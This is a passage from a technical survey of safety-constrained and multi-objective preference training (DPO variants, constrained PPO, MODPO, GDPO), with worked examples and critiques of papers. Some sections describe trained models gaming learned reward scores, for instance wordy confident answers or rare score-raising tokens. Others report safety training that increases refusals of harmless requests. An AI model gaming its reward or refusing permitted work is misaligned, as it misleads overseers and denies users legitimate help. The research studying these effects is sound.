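The probability of each harm comparison can then be written in terms of the language model, with Z_λ(x) cancelling as in ordinary DPO. This expression also depends on the reward r, which comes from a model π_r trained with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, since β log(π_r/π_ref) gives reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

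After this substitution, π_ref cancels too, and the loss is the same as SACPO's second-stage loss, though the two are derived differently. Primal-Dual DPO starts training again from the model before preference training and uses π_r only to compute the loss, while SACPO retrains π_r itself. Primal-Dual DPO's main addition is a rule for λ, which estimates the new model's average cost after each training run and adjusts λ before training again.

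The convergence theorem assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit and that an upper bound on the multiplier is known. It also assumes bounded scores, Bradley-Terry choices, exact minimisation in each round, and people who label fresh responses from each round's model. Each response needs several labels because the algorithm calculates its cost from the share of labels that are "unsafe". Reliable estimates need many labels per response. If the true cost is −3, ten annotators would all say "safe" about 62% of the time, and the estimated cost would then be minus infinity. The theorem covers a policy that chooses at random among the models from all rounds.

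The error bound also depends on how well the stored comparisons cover the trained models' responses. For a response that appears in no comparison, the bound is at least the maximum cost, so it is no tighter than the assumption that costs are bounded. Du and colleagues' second algorithm removes this dependence by collecting new comparisons during training and favouring responses with little data.

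Because online labelling is expensive, the experiments mostly fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The fixed-λ version trains two models and fits on one GPU with 96 GB of memory, whereas Safe RLHF trains three models: a reward model, a cost model and a policy. An adaptive version starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and uses an existing cost model to update λ. It improved results considerably in less than an hour on four such GPUs.

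### Old responses and the trained model's true cost

| Method | Scoring models needed | Language models trained | Source of λ | Measures cost on new responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Reward and cost | One, repeatedly | Adjusted each round | Yes |
| SACPO | None | Two | Set by hand | No |
| SafeDPO | None | One | None (strict limit) | No |
| Primal-Dual DPO, fixed λ | None | Two | Set by hand | No |
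| Primal-Dual DPO, adaptive | Cost | Two | Adjusted during training | Yes |

A limit on harm applies to the trained model's responses, but the stored pairs contain responses from earlier models. This mismatch is hard to detect from the DPO loss, which depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose a reference model assigns 10% probability to a stored safe answer and 10% to a stored harmful one, and training cuts these to 5% and 0.1%. The loss improves because the safe answer is now 50 times as likely as the harmful one. But about 15 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss is the same whether those are polite refusals or new harmful answers.

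Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that the probability of the preferred responses fell markedly when they trained Gemma-2 with DPO and with SafeDPO. The loss rewards a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses, so the probability of the rejected responses presumably fell further, with the lost probability going to text outside the pairs. Changing β in these methods also did not predictably control the drift from the reference model.

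Their broader test covered eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much harder to provoke into harmful answers, so the new text was mostly safe on these tests, but both methods increased refusals of harmless requests and lowered the quality of ordinary answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, adds a penalty for raising or lowering the probability of each stored response. It made models nearly as safe as DPO did, without the same side effects. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, so some of its lead may come from tuning. The penalty applies only to stored responses.

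The results of training still need to be measured even when a method has statistical guarantees. Latham and Moharrami state that their error bounds for learning from a fixed batch of comparisons don't cover individual prompts, individual responses or a change in the distribution of the data.

Measuring the average cost is easy if a cost model is available. Given the spread of costs in the Constrained DPO experiment, 4,000 responses to 1,000 prompts give a standard error between 0.26 and 0.53, depending on how similar the responses to the same prompt are. It is harder to trust the cost model on text that differs from its training data, since even the cost models in Safe RLHF, which were retrained each round, became less accurate after the first round.

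### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

A low DPO loss doesn't show that the model prefers safe responses either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Let d be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let d_ref be its value under the reference model. Training raises d from d_ref towards an ideal value, which is d_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. If d_ref is negative enough, the ideal value is also negative, and a model that reaches it still favours the rejected response.

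Let d_ref be the reference model's log-probability of the safe response minus that of the unsafe one. If the safe response's reward is higher by 2 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy still favors the unsafe response when d_ref is below −20. Long responses can easily get there because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens and the safe response's tokens are on average 18% less likely, d_ref is about −40. The same difference under the ideal policy, d, is then about −20, so the unsafe response is still far more probable.

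Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives in such cases. This seems too strong, because if the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, the DPO loss is lowest at d = −20, where the policy is also optimal for the KL-penalised reward. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning solution prefers the rejected response here because that is the optimal trade-off with the KL penalty. The condition therefore determines whether the shared optimum agrees with people's rankings, and a constrained method can fail to meet it whether it uses PPO or DPO.

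The paper's more useful point is about training. DPO's gradient weights each pair by σ(−β(d − d_ref)), which starts at 50% and shrinks as d rises. In the example, it falls to 12% at d = −20 and 1.8% at d = 0, so the pair loses most of its weight before the model stops favouring the unsafe response. SafeDPO's margin counteracts this. With Δ = 10, the weight at d = 0 is 99.8%. But Kim and colleagues got high safety even with no margin, so weak gradients were probably not a serious problem on their data. Yang and colleagues propose explicitly constraining the trained model to favour the preferred response.

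### Results against PPO-based training

Direct comparisons show no consistent advantage for either approach. Human ratings did not distinguish SafeDPO from Safe RLHF. In an evaluation by SACPO's developers, GPT-4 rated SACPO's models more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF's, using the separate prompt sets for helpfulness and safety described earlier. SACPO used data comparable to Beaver-v1's and less data than the later Beaver models.

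Du and colleagues got a different ranking when they used Safe RLHF's reward and cost models as judges. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Beaver-v3 beat every fixed-λ version of Primal-Dual DPO, and those versions mostly did better than SACPO and SafeDPO. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Primal-Dual DPO came first. The group that trained Beaver-v3 also trained these judges, which may therefore favour it on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Similarly, in the earlier comparison with RePO, SACPO ranked ahead of Beaver-v1 under GPT-4o but behind it under the cost model.

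Du and colleagues describe Beaver-v3's lead over the DPO-based models as a trade-off for those models' lower memory use. But Beaver-v3 was also trained on three rounds of new responses, labels and red-team prompts, while the DPO-based models were trained on a fixed dataset, so its lead could come from PPO or from the fresh data. Running SafeDPO or SACPO for three rounds, with new labelled responses from the latest model each time, would help separate the two effects.

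## Constraints against overoptimizing several reward models

The constraints described so far mostly limit harm, while training pushes the helpfulness score as high as the KL penalty allows. But a learned score only estimates what people want, and past a certain point, answers get worse as the score rises. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses constraints to bring each of several scores up to that point and no further.

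### Why several scores are harder to stop than one

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because they have to judge new responses throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaces them with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, which labels the data used to train a second reward model. A language model is then trained to maximise the second model's score, and the gold model's score shows when quality starts to fall. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), typical symptoms in real models are wordy, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

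The effect also appears with a more realistic judge. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of the starting model. The trained model's win rate fell from 50.8% after 79 steps to 46.8% after 158 steps, although the reward model's score had kept rising.

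When training uses a single reward model, a developer can check quality periodically and stop when it peaks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists such stopping rules among the current remedies. With several reward models, raising one score further may start to reduce quality while raising another would still improve it. Fixed weights don't solve this, because weights that work well for one length of training may be wrong for a longer run.

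### The experiment's stand-in for quality

In a small case study, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, using about 35,000 lines for training. They scored the model's line against the one in the transcript in two ways. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same type, such as question or directive, and 0 otherwise. An average intent score of 0.48 means that 48% of the model's lines had the same type as the transcript's.

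The experiment used an average of six other text metrics in place of human judgment. Three of them (SacreBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE-2) also measure overlap with the transcript, and the other three measure how varied and long the text is. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose an average that would fall when either score went too high and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether constraints help with overoptimization, but not how common the problem is.

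The sample outputs show that this average tracks quality only loosely. In one conversation, a speaker has just failed to get into NYU. One model generates a question about what happened. Another generates a question about college plans and stops mid-sentence, yet its reply scores higher, at 0.66 against 0.62.

### Finding the proxy points

To find the proxy points, the team trained models on one score at a time, with five random seeds each and no KL penalty. For both scores, the quality average first rose and then fell. Each score's proxy point is its value where the quality average peaked.

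Proxy points found this way can be wrong for training on both scores, because raising one score usually changes the other. Suppose both scores start at 0 and quality is −(m − 1)² − (i − 1)², where m and i are the rescaled METEOR and intent scores. Quality is then highest when both equal 1. If training on METEOR alone leaves intent at 0, quality peaks at m = 1, the correct value. If intent rises by half as much as METEOR, quality peaks at m = 1.2, because the gain from intent at first outweighs the loss from raising METEOR past 1. If intent falls by half as much as METEOR rises, quality peaks at m = 0.4.

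Moskovitz and colleagues therefore estimated quality as a function of both scores. They pooled the measurements from all ten runs, fitted a polynomial of degree 10, and took its highest point, ignoring areas with little data. This gave thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, and the constrained models did better with these than with thresholds found separately.

The fit is less secure than this result suggests. The team fitted a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has at least 66 coefficients, to about 200 measurements from ten training runs. No run reached the highest point on the fitted surface. That point stayed in the same area when the team used only a quarter of the measurements, but those came from the same ten runs.

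### Five ways to use the thresholds

| Method | What it maximises | Requirement for each score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the scores to their proxy points | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | At most its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exactly its proxy point |

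Ordinary PPO and All-PPO also keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.5 by raising the KL coefficient when the divergence is too high and lowering it when it is too low, so the coefficient already works like a multiplier. In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, staying close to the reference model is the main objective, and only the requirements on the scores make the model change.

PPO-SAT uses no multipliers and penalises the squared distance between each score and its proxy point. As the algorithm is written, the penalty applies to single responses, which causes a problem when a score can only be 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, a line of the right type gets a penalty of 0.52² = 0.27 and a line of the wrong type gets 0.48² = 0.23, so the penalty slightly favours the wrong type. This may be one reason PPO-SAT did worse than the best constrained methods.

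The difference between μ-PPO and ξ-PPO matters when the two scores tend to rise together. Suppose that 40% of the reference model's lines have both the right intent and a high METEOR score, 40% have neither, 10% have only the right intent and 10% only a high METEOR score. The targets are 70% for METEOR and 55% for intent. The policies that stay closest to the reference model are:

| Requirement | METEOR multiplier | Intent multiplier | High METEOR | Right intent |
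|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least the target (μ-PPO) | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 62% |
| Exactly the target (ξ-PPO) | 1.09 | −0.42 | 70% | 55% |

Raising the METEOR score to its target also pushes the intent score above its own target. If the constraint only requires intent to be at least its target, the multiplier can fall to zero, which removes the incentive to raise intent further but can't push it back down. An equality constraint needs a multiplier that can turn negative, so that a score above the target counts against a response.

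### Keeping the multipliers within bounds

In practice, noisy estimates can make the multipliers unstable. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pass each one through a function that limits its range. For the inequality methods this is the sigmoid, with values between 0 and 1, and for ξ-PPO it is tanh, with values between −1 and 1. If w_i is the resulting weight of score i, N the number of scores, A_i the advantage for score i and A_KL the advantage for staying close to the reference model, PPO uses

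A = (N − Σ w_i) · A_KL + Σ w_i · A_i.

When a score is below its target, its weight grows and the weight on staying close to the reference model shrinks by the same amount.

These bounds also limit how heavily training can weight one score. With two scores, if one has a weight of zero or less, the KL term has a weight of at least 1, so the other score's weight can never exceed the KL weight. The ξ-PPO row in the table requires a negative intent weight and a METEOR weight 1.09 times the KL weight, so the bounded version could not reach it without rescaling the scores.

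Two smaller changes also helped. The team used little momentum when updating the multipliers, because momentum kept the weights high for too long after the model had met a requirement. To check whether the model met the requirements, they used the responses' actual scores instead of the critics' predictions, which were too inaccurate early in training and could make a requirement look satisfied when it wasn't.

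### What the constrained models achieved

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest quality averages, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. Each method also did what its requirement asked for. ξ-PPO held both scores near their thresholds, All-PPO stayed below them, and μ-PPO let intent climb past its proxy point, as in the example. This may explain its slightly lower final quality.

All-PPO did worse, probably because its objective pushes the scores up while its constraints push them down. Its multipliers and scores swung widely during training. ξ-PPO's multiplier for METEOR also oscillated, though with long stable periods. Averaging over seeds can hide such swings, and the standard convergence guarantees described earlier don't rule them out.

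The team gave ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to tune their weights, the number needed to find the proxy points. The computing effort was therefore equal, but PPO's search was narrow. All ten weightings used values between 0.25 and 1 for both scores, so none could keep a score from rising as a negative multiplier can. The team also kept the KL target at 0.5, although quality peaked at a certain KL divergence in the single-score runs too. Tuning that target would have been an obvious way to reduce overoptimization with the same access to the quality measure.

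Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adapting the weights during training is an advantage because even the correct multipliers, if held fixed, are not guaranteed to lead to the constrained solution. In the ideal case, the KL term in ξ-PPO ensures that they do, so any advantage over the best fixed weights must come from how training proceeds, as with Safe RLHF.

Thresholds 10% lower gave faster progress at first, because the model met them early and could then move back towards the reference model, but quality levelled off sooner. Thresholds 10% higher also gave worse results. A 10% change is large for this task, since intent ranged only from roughly 0.44 to 0.50 and METEOR from 0.18 to 0.23 in the single-score runs. The higher thresholds, about 0.53 and 0.25, were above both ranges. The model probably couldn't reach them, so the multipliers stayed high and the KL term lost its influence.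 The test shows that badly chosen thresholds reduce quality, but it doesn't establish that 0.48 and 0.23 are the best ones.

The team also trained PPO and ξ-PPO with three seeds each for 384,000 steps, three times the usual 128,000. ξ-PPO maintained its quality better than PPO, but one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual number of steps, when METEOR fell below its threshold and quality dropped with it.

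### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs before the constrained run could begin. NM-PPO, a variant of ξ-PPO, searches for them during a single run. It uses the Nelder-Mead method, which looks for a maximum by comparing values, without gradients.

With two scores, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the model to reach each pair in turn, and the quality measure then ranks the three. The search replaces the worst pair by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if the worst pair is (0.44, 0.20), where the first number is the intent threshold, and the others are (0.46, 0.21) and (0.45, 0.22), their midpoint is (0.455, 0.215), so the search next tries (0.47, 0.23). If this beats all three, the search also tries (0.485, 0.245), which is twice as far from the midpoint in the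 same direction. If it does badly, the search tries a point halfway between the midpoint and the worst pair, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

NM-PPO achieved strong quality in 256,000 steps, less than a fifth of the roughly 1.4 million that the other methods needed for ten preliminary runs and a final one. Another test added BLEU as a third score and gave ordinary PPO 15 tuning runs. NM-PPO did better with a third of the training steps. However, BLEU is also one of the six metrics in the quality average, so it was closer to the real target than a learned score would normally be.

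The search needs a good starting point, so the team chose the first triangle of threshold pairs by slightly changing the untrained model's scores. Random thresholds often required combinations that the model couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Each pair gets at most an eighth of the training steps, so if every pair were hard to reach, a run would test only eight, including the initial three. One run stopped at a local maximum, while others found the best point on the fitted surface. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair.

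### Does a score threshold fix the quality?

Every version of the method needs some access to the true objective. For a real assistant, this means either pausing training to collect human ratings or using another model as the judge, whose ratings could also be wrong. Unless the thresholds stay valid for a while, they don't reduce the number of ratings needed.

It is doubtful that the proxy points are right for μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, because many policies with the same average score differ in quality. The runs used to find the proxy points had no KL penalty, whereas μ-PPO and ξ-PPO look for the policy closest to the reference model that reaches the same scores. The two policies can differ considerably at the same METEOR and intent values. NM-PPO partly avoids this problem by measuring quality on models trained with ξ-PPO. But it doesn't measure again when it returns to a pair of values within 5%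 of one it has already tried, although the model may have changed since then.

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested ξ-PPO with learned reward models. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons, which they used to train reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The language model was again Alpaca-7B. They ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the score at which the gold model's rating began to fall in each run, and used the most cautious of these scores as the threshold.

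They also replaced tanh with clipping of the multiplier between −1 and 1, so the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the score passes its target. In the original update, the multiplier's step is proportional to the slope of tanh. At a multiplier of 2, where the weight is 0.96, the slope is only 0.07, so the weight barely moves when the score passes its target. GPT-2's training had many updates in which to recover, but this experiment used large batches and few updates.

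Constrained PPO held the reward model's score near the threshold, yet the gold model's score kept changing. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward model's score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. Constrained PPO also had the most unstable response lengths of the methods compared. In the final comparison, their own method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), did better than constrained PPO, PPO with and without a KL penalty, and two ensemble methods. The ensemble methods follow *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One uses the lowest score from several reward models, and the other uses their average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

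This is the best available evidence on ξ-PPO with learned scores, though it comes from the developers of a competing method. It also uses only one reward model at a time, so it doesn't test joint proxy points or the balance between several scores. An unstable multiplier could also explain part of the result, since the model can keep changing in quality while its average score stays near the target.

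### Different assumptions about the error

A proxy point is useful if the score's reliability depends mainly on how high the score is. BSPO instead assumes that a reward model is reliable on text similar to its training data. BSPO's reward model also predicts how likely each token would be in that data. If a token's predicted probability is below 0.0001, training gives the critic a very low target value for that token, which discourages the policy from using such tokens.

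In three runs of ordinary PPO, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when a response contained no unfamiliar tokens, but on only 58% to 62% when it did. The share of responses with unfamiliar tokens grew during training. This helps explain why quality can change while the average score stays constant, since the model can replace familiar responses with unfamiliar ones whose scores are less accurate.

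Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the weaker assumption that the learned score and the true reward have a correlation of r on the reference model's behaviour. The true reward could be any function that meets this condition, and their method, Max-Min, looks for the policy with the best result under the worst such function. This correlation is between a score and the true reward, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues deal with correlation between two scores.

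Let R be the learned score, shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model. The true reward, on the same scale, is then rR plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with R. In the worst case, this part penalises every change from the reference model that R doesn't account for. The guaranteed improvement over the reference model is therefore

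r · E_π[R] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[R]²),

where χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference model.

In the earlier three-response example, the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each response equally often. If r = 0.4, always giving the top-scoring response has a guaranteed improvement of −0.42, so it could be worse than not training. Giving the top response 60% of the time and the second 40% has a guaranteed improvement of +0.30, even though its average score is lower. Each response's probability is then proportional to its score, which makes the second square root zero.

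Liu and colleagues tested this method on a language model, using a 70-million-parameter model for the learned score and an 8-billion-parameter model for the true reward. They compared it with an ensemble and with occupancy-regularized policy optimization, which penalizes the whole χ² distance instead of only the part that R does not explain.

| Method | Learned score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
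| Reference model | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Occupancy-regularized | −0.23 | 16.51 |
| Max-Min | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |

Among the trained models, those with higher learned scores had lower true rewards. Max-Min had the best worst-case result, which is what it maximises, but a lower true reward than the occupancy-regularized method. However, that method had an advantage because its developers choose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

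Max-Min needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one without some true rewards. They suggest estimating r from a labelled sample. With 100 labels and an estimate of 0.4, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55, which leaves a wide range of possible penalties. With 1,000 labels, the interval narrows to 0.35 to 0.45. Even an exact value describes only the reference model's responses, and the true reward can be arbitrarily bad on responses that the reference model never gives.

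A variant called Linear Max-Min is closer to the problem of combining several scores. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and protects against the worst set of non-negative weights that fits the correlation. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic and pandemic control, but not on their language model task, where the reward had only one feature. It did best when the worst case used the features it had trained with, and did less well when the true reward depended on other features.

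## Training on several preferences with chosen weights

A developer who sets no limit on any score can choose the weights directly. With two scores, helpfulness r and harmlessness h (the cost with its sign reversed), training maximises

E[ω r(x, y) + (1 − ω) h(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where ω is the weight on helpfulness, between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is itself a single score, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. Apart from Safe RLHF's imitation term, this is Safe RLHF's objective with the multiplier frozen at (1 − ω)/ω.

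The drawback is that each weighting requires training a separate model. Covering the possible weightings in steps of 0.2 takes six training runs with two scores, 21 with three and 56 with four.

Evenly spaced weights also give unevenly spaced results. In the earlier three-response example, with β = 1, the ideal policies are:

| Weight on helpfulness | Harmful | Useful | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
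|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| 0.8 | 38.6% | 47.2% | 14.2% | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 12.9% | 52.2% | 35.0% | 1.43 | −1.06 |
| 0.4 | 2.9% | 39.0% | 58.1% | 0.87 | −2.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 23.0% | 76.5% | 0.48 | −2.50 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 11.9% | 88.0% | 0.24 | −2.76 |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.6 cuts the average cost by 3.5 points, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0 cuts it by only 0.7. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) explains that equal changes in weight can move the scores unequal distances along the Pareto front. Its method trains models at a few weights, measures the distances between neighbouring models' scores, and chooses new weights to space the scores equally along the front. In the example, the halfway point is at a weight of about 0.7. The method spreads the results more evenly, but it still has to train a model for each weight and repeat the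 training while it finds the right spacing.

### MODPO: the other objectives as a margin

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces reinforcement learning with a loss on stored comparisons. Its method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), needs comparisons for one objective and a reward model for each of the others.

Suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness. The exact solution π_ω for the weighted score satisfies

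ω r(x, y) + (1 − ω) h(x, y) = β log(π_ω(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_ω(x).

Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = (1/ω) · [β log(π_ω(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (1 − ω) h(x, y) + β log Z_ω(x)].

As in DPO, Z_ω(x) cancels in the difference between two rewards. With y_w as the more helpful response and y_l as the less helpful one, the loss is

−log σ((1/ω) · [β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − (1 − ω)(h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l))]).

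The last term is the margin. If the more helpful response is also safer, the margin is positive, and the model has to favour that response more strongly to reach the same loss. If it is less safe, the margin is negative, and the model can end up favouring the other response. In the example, the harmful answer is more helpful than the useful one but scores five points lower on harmlessness. At ω = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the useful answer is about 1.2 times as likely as the harmful one, which matches the table.

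MODPO needs a harmlessness model before training starts. A developer can train one and reuse it for every weight, or use a public one. In their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a language model π_h trained with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons, with β log(π_h/π_ref) as the score h. With this score, MODPO is ordinary DPO with a KL coefficient of β/ω and a different reference, whose log-probabilities are a weighted average of those of π_ref and π_h. SACPO instead uses its first-stage model alone as the reference. π_h also serves as the result for ω = 0, where the MODPO loss would divide by zero.

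If no objective has comparisons, training can use random labels instead. Random labels favour no response, so the reward models alone determine what the model learns.

### MODPO against weighted reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs at six weights. In one version, existing reward and cost models relabelled the pairs, so the same models could serve as ground truth in testing. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of weighted reinforcement learning at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because refusing is easy to learn. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5, but it came with slightly more drift from the reference model.

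With the original human labels, MODPO again gave the better trade-off, as rated by GPT-3.5 for helpfulness and GPT-4 for harmlessness. With the relabelled data, MODPO also beat a simpler approach that adds the DPO losses for the two sets of comparisons, with weights ω and 1 − ω. That approach may be harder to train because it learns from two sets of noisy labels at once.

In a second task, LLaMA-7B used a given text to answer questions. MODPO beat weighted reinforcement learning when overall preference was combined with relevance, factuality or completeness. The test scores came from the reward models used in training, so they don't show how much of the improvement a reader would notice.

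MODPO's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute. Each model took 4.0 GPU hours for the safety task and 9.4 for question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for reinforcement learning. Training for all six safety weights therefore took about 24 GPU hours instead of 83. But MODPO still needs a separate training run for each weighting, as reinforcement learning does.

### One model for every weighting

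A single model can cover all weightings if it receives the weights as input. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this property controllability and distinguishes it from alignment to one fixed preference. A controllable model changes its behaviour systematically when the user states different priorities.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* compares several ways to supply the weights. Rewards-in-Context writes a target value for each score into the prompt and fine-tunes the model on responses labelled with their scores. The developer has to know the range of each score and convert a user's weights into targets. Panacea inserts the weights into the small matrices that fine-tuning adds to the network, and trains on randomly chosen weights. Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) writes the weights themselves into the prompt.

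The paper's own method, MAESTRO, also states the weights in the prompt, for example "80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses PPO to train the model on the matching weighted score. Earlier methods draw the training weights from a fixed distribution, but the right distribution depends on the objectives. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness, where sampling mostly extreme weights restored it. MAESTRO therefore keeps adjusting the distribution towards weights for which the current model's weighted score is low.

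MAESTRO produced the best Pareto front of the methods compared on most of the dialogue and summarization tasks, which had up to three objectives. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative and about a tenth as many as training one model per weighting.

But even a well-trained model can have a low weighted score if no response does well on both objectives. This happens in the three-response example, where the ideal policy's weighted score is 2.64 at ω = 1 and 2.76 at ω = 0, but only 1.28 at ω = 0.6. MAESTRO's rule would keep returning to the balanced weights in this example even if the model could not improve. Comparing each score with the best achievable one would avoid this, but finding those best scores would again require the separate training runs.

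To measure steerability, researchers usually sweep the weights and plot the resulting scores. *MATO* (2026) changed the weight on helpfulness relative to humour from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. A model that had not been trained to follow weights scored highly when they were stated in its prompt, but its points were badly spread along the front. A model thus needs training to respond well to stated weights. A test should also check that raising a weight raises the corresponding score, because the points can form a good front even when they are in the wrong order.

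### When normalisation hides a reward

Many recent training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. It needs no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up to get R_i. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows how this loses information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two responses. If the summed rewards are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the sums are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same even though the better response now meets both goals instead of one.

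Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A_i = Σ_k ω_k · (r_k,i − mean of r_k)/(standard deviation of r_k).

It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this rescaling, with equal weights of 1, a response that wins on one reward gets +0.71 and one that wins on both gets +1.41.

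Normalising each reward separately doesn't recover every distinction lost by summing the rewards first. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), so the sums are all equal. They say GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero.

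The results favour GDPO, though by modest margins in most tests. The most reliable comparison averaged five runs of training models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting under GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. When trained using GRPO without the standard deviation in its formula, the model produced no correctly formatted responses.

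For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
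| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Every trained model was less accurate than its starting model, so GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers but did not eliminate it. A difference of two or three points is less than one problem out of 30. On the easier tests, the two larger models sometimes did slightly better with GRPO than with GDPO.

Later work applies GDPO to other tasks. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent with several rewards.

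### One easy reward can dominate

The length limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics. Both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses very little, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

GRPO's normalisation partly explains this. If every response in a group is correct, the weighted sum varies only with length. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is then proportional to the length weight, so the weight cancels and weights of 0.25 and 1 give the same advantages. The weight matters only in groups where both rewards vary.

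GDPO keeps the weight, but its normalisation amplifies rare differences between responses. If one response out of 16 is too long, its normalised length reward is −3.75. If half of the 16 responses are correct, the normalised accuracy rewards are about ±0.97. Even with the length weight halved, the penalty for the overlong response is nearly twice the penalty for a wrong answer.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. DeepSeek-R1-7B then reached 57.7% on AIME under GDPO, above its starting accuracy, with 12.3% of responses over the length limit. Under GRPO, it reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects. This approach requires a clear order of priority among the goals, and it suits goals that a program can check more than it suits qualities such as humour.

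### What a weight or multiplier means after normalisation

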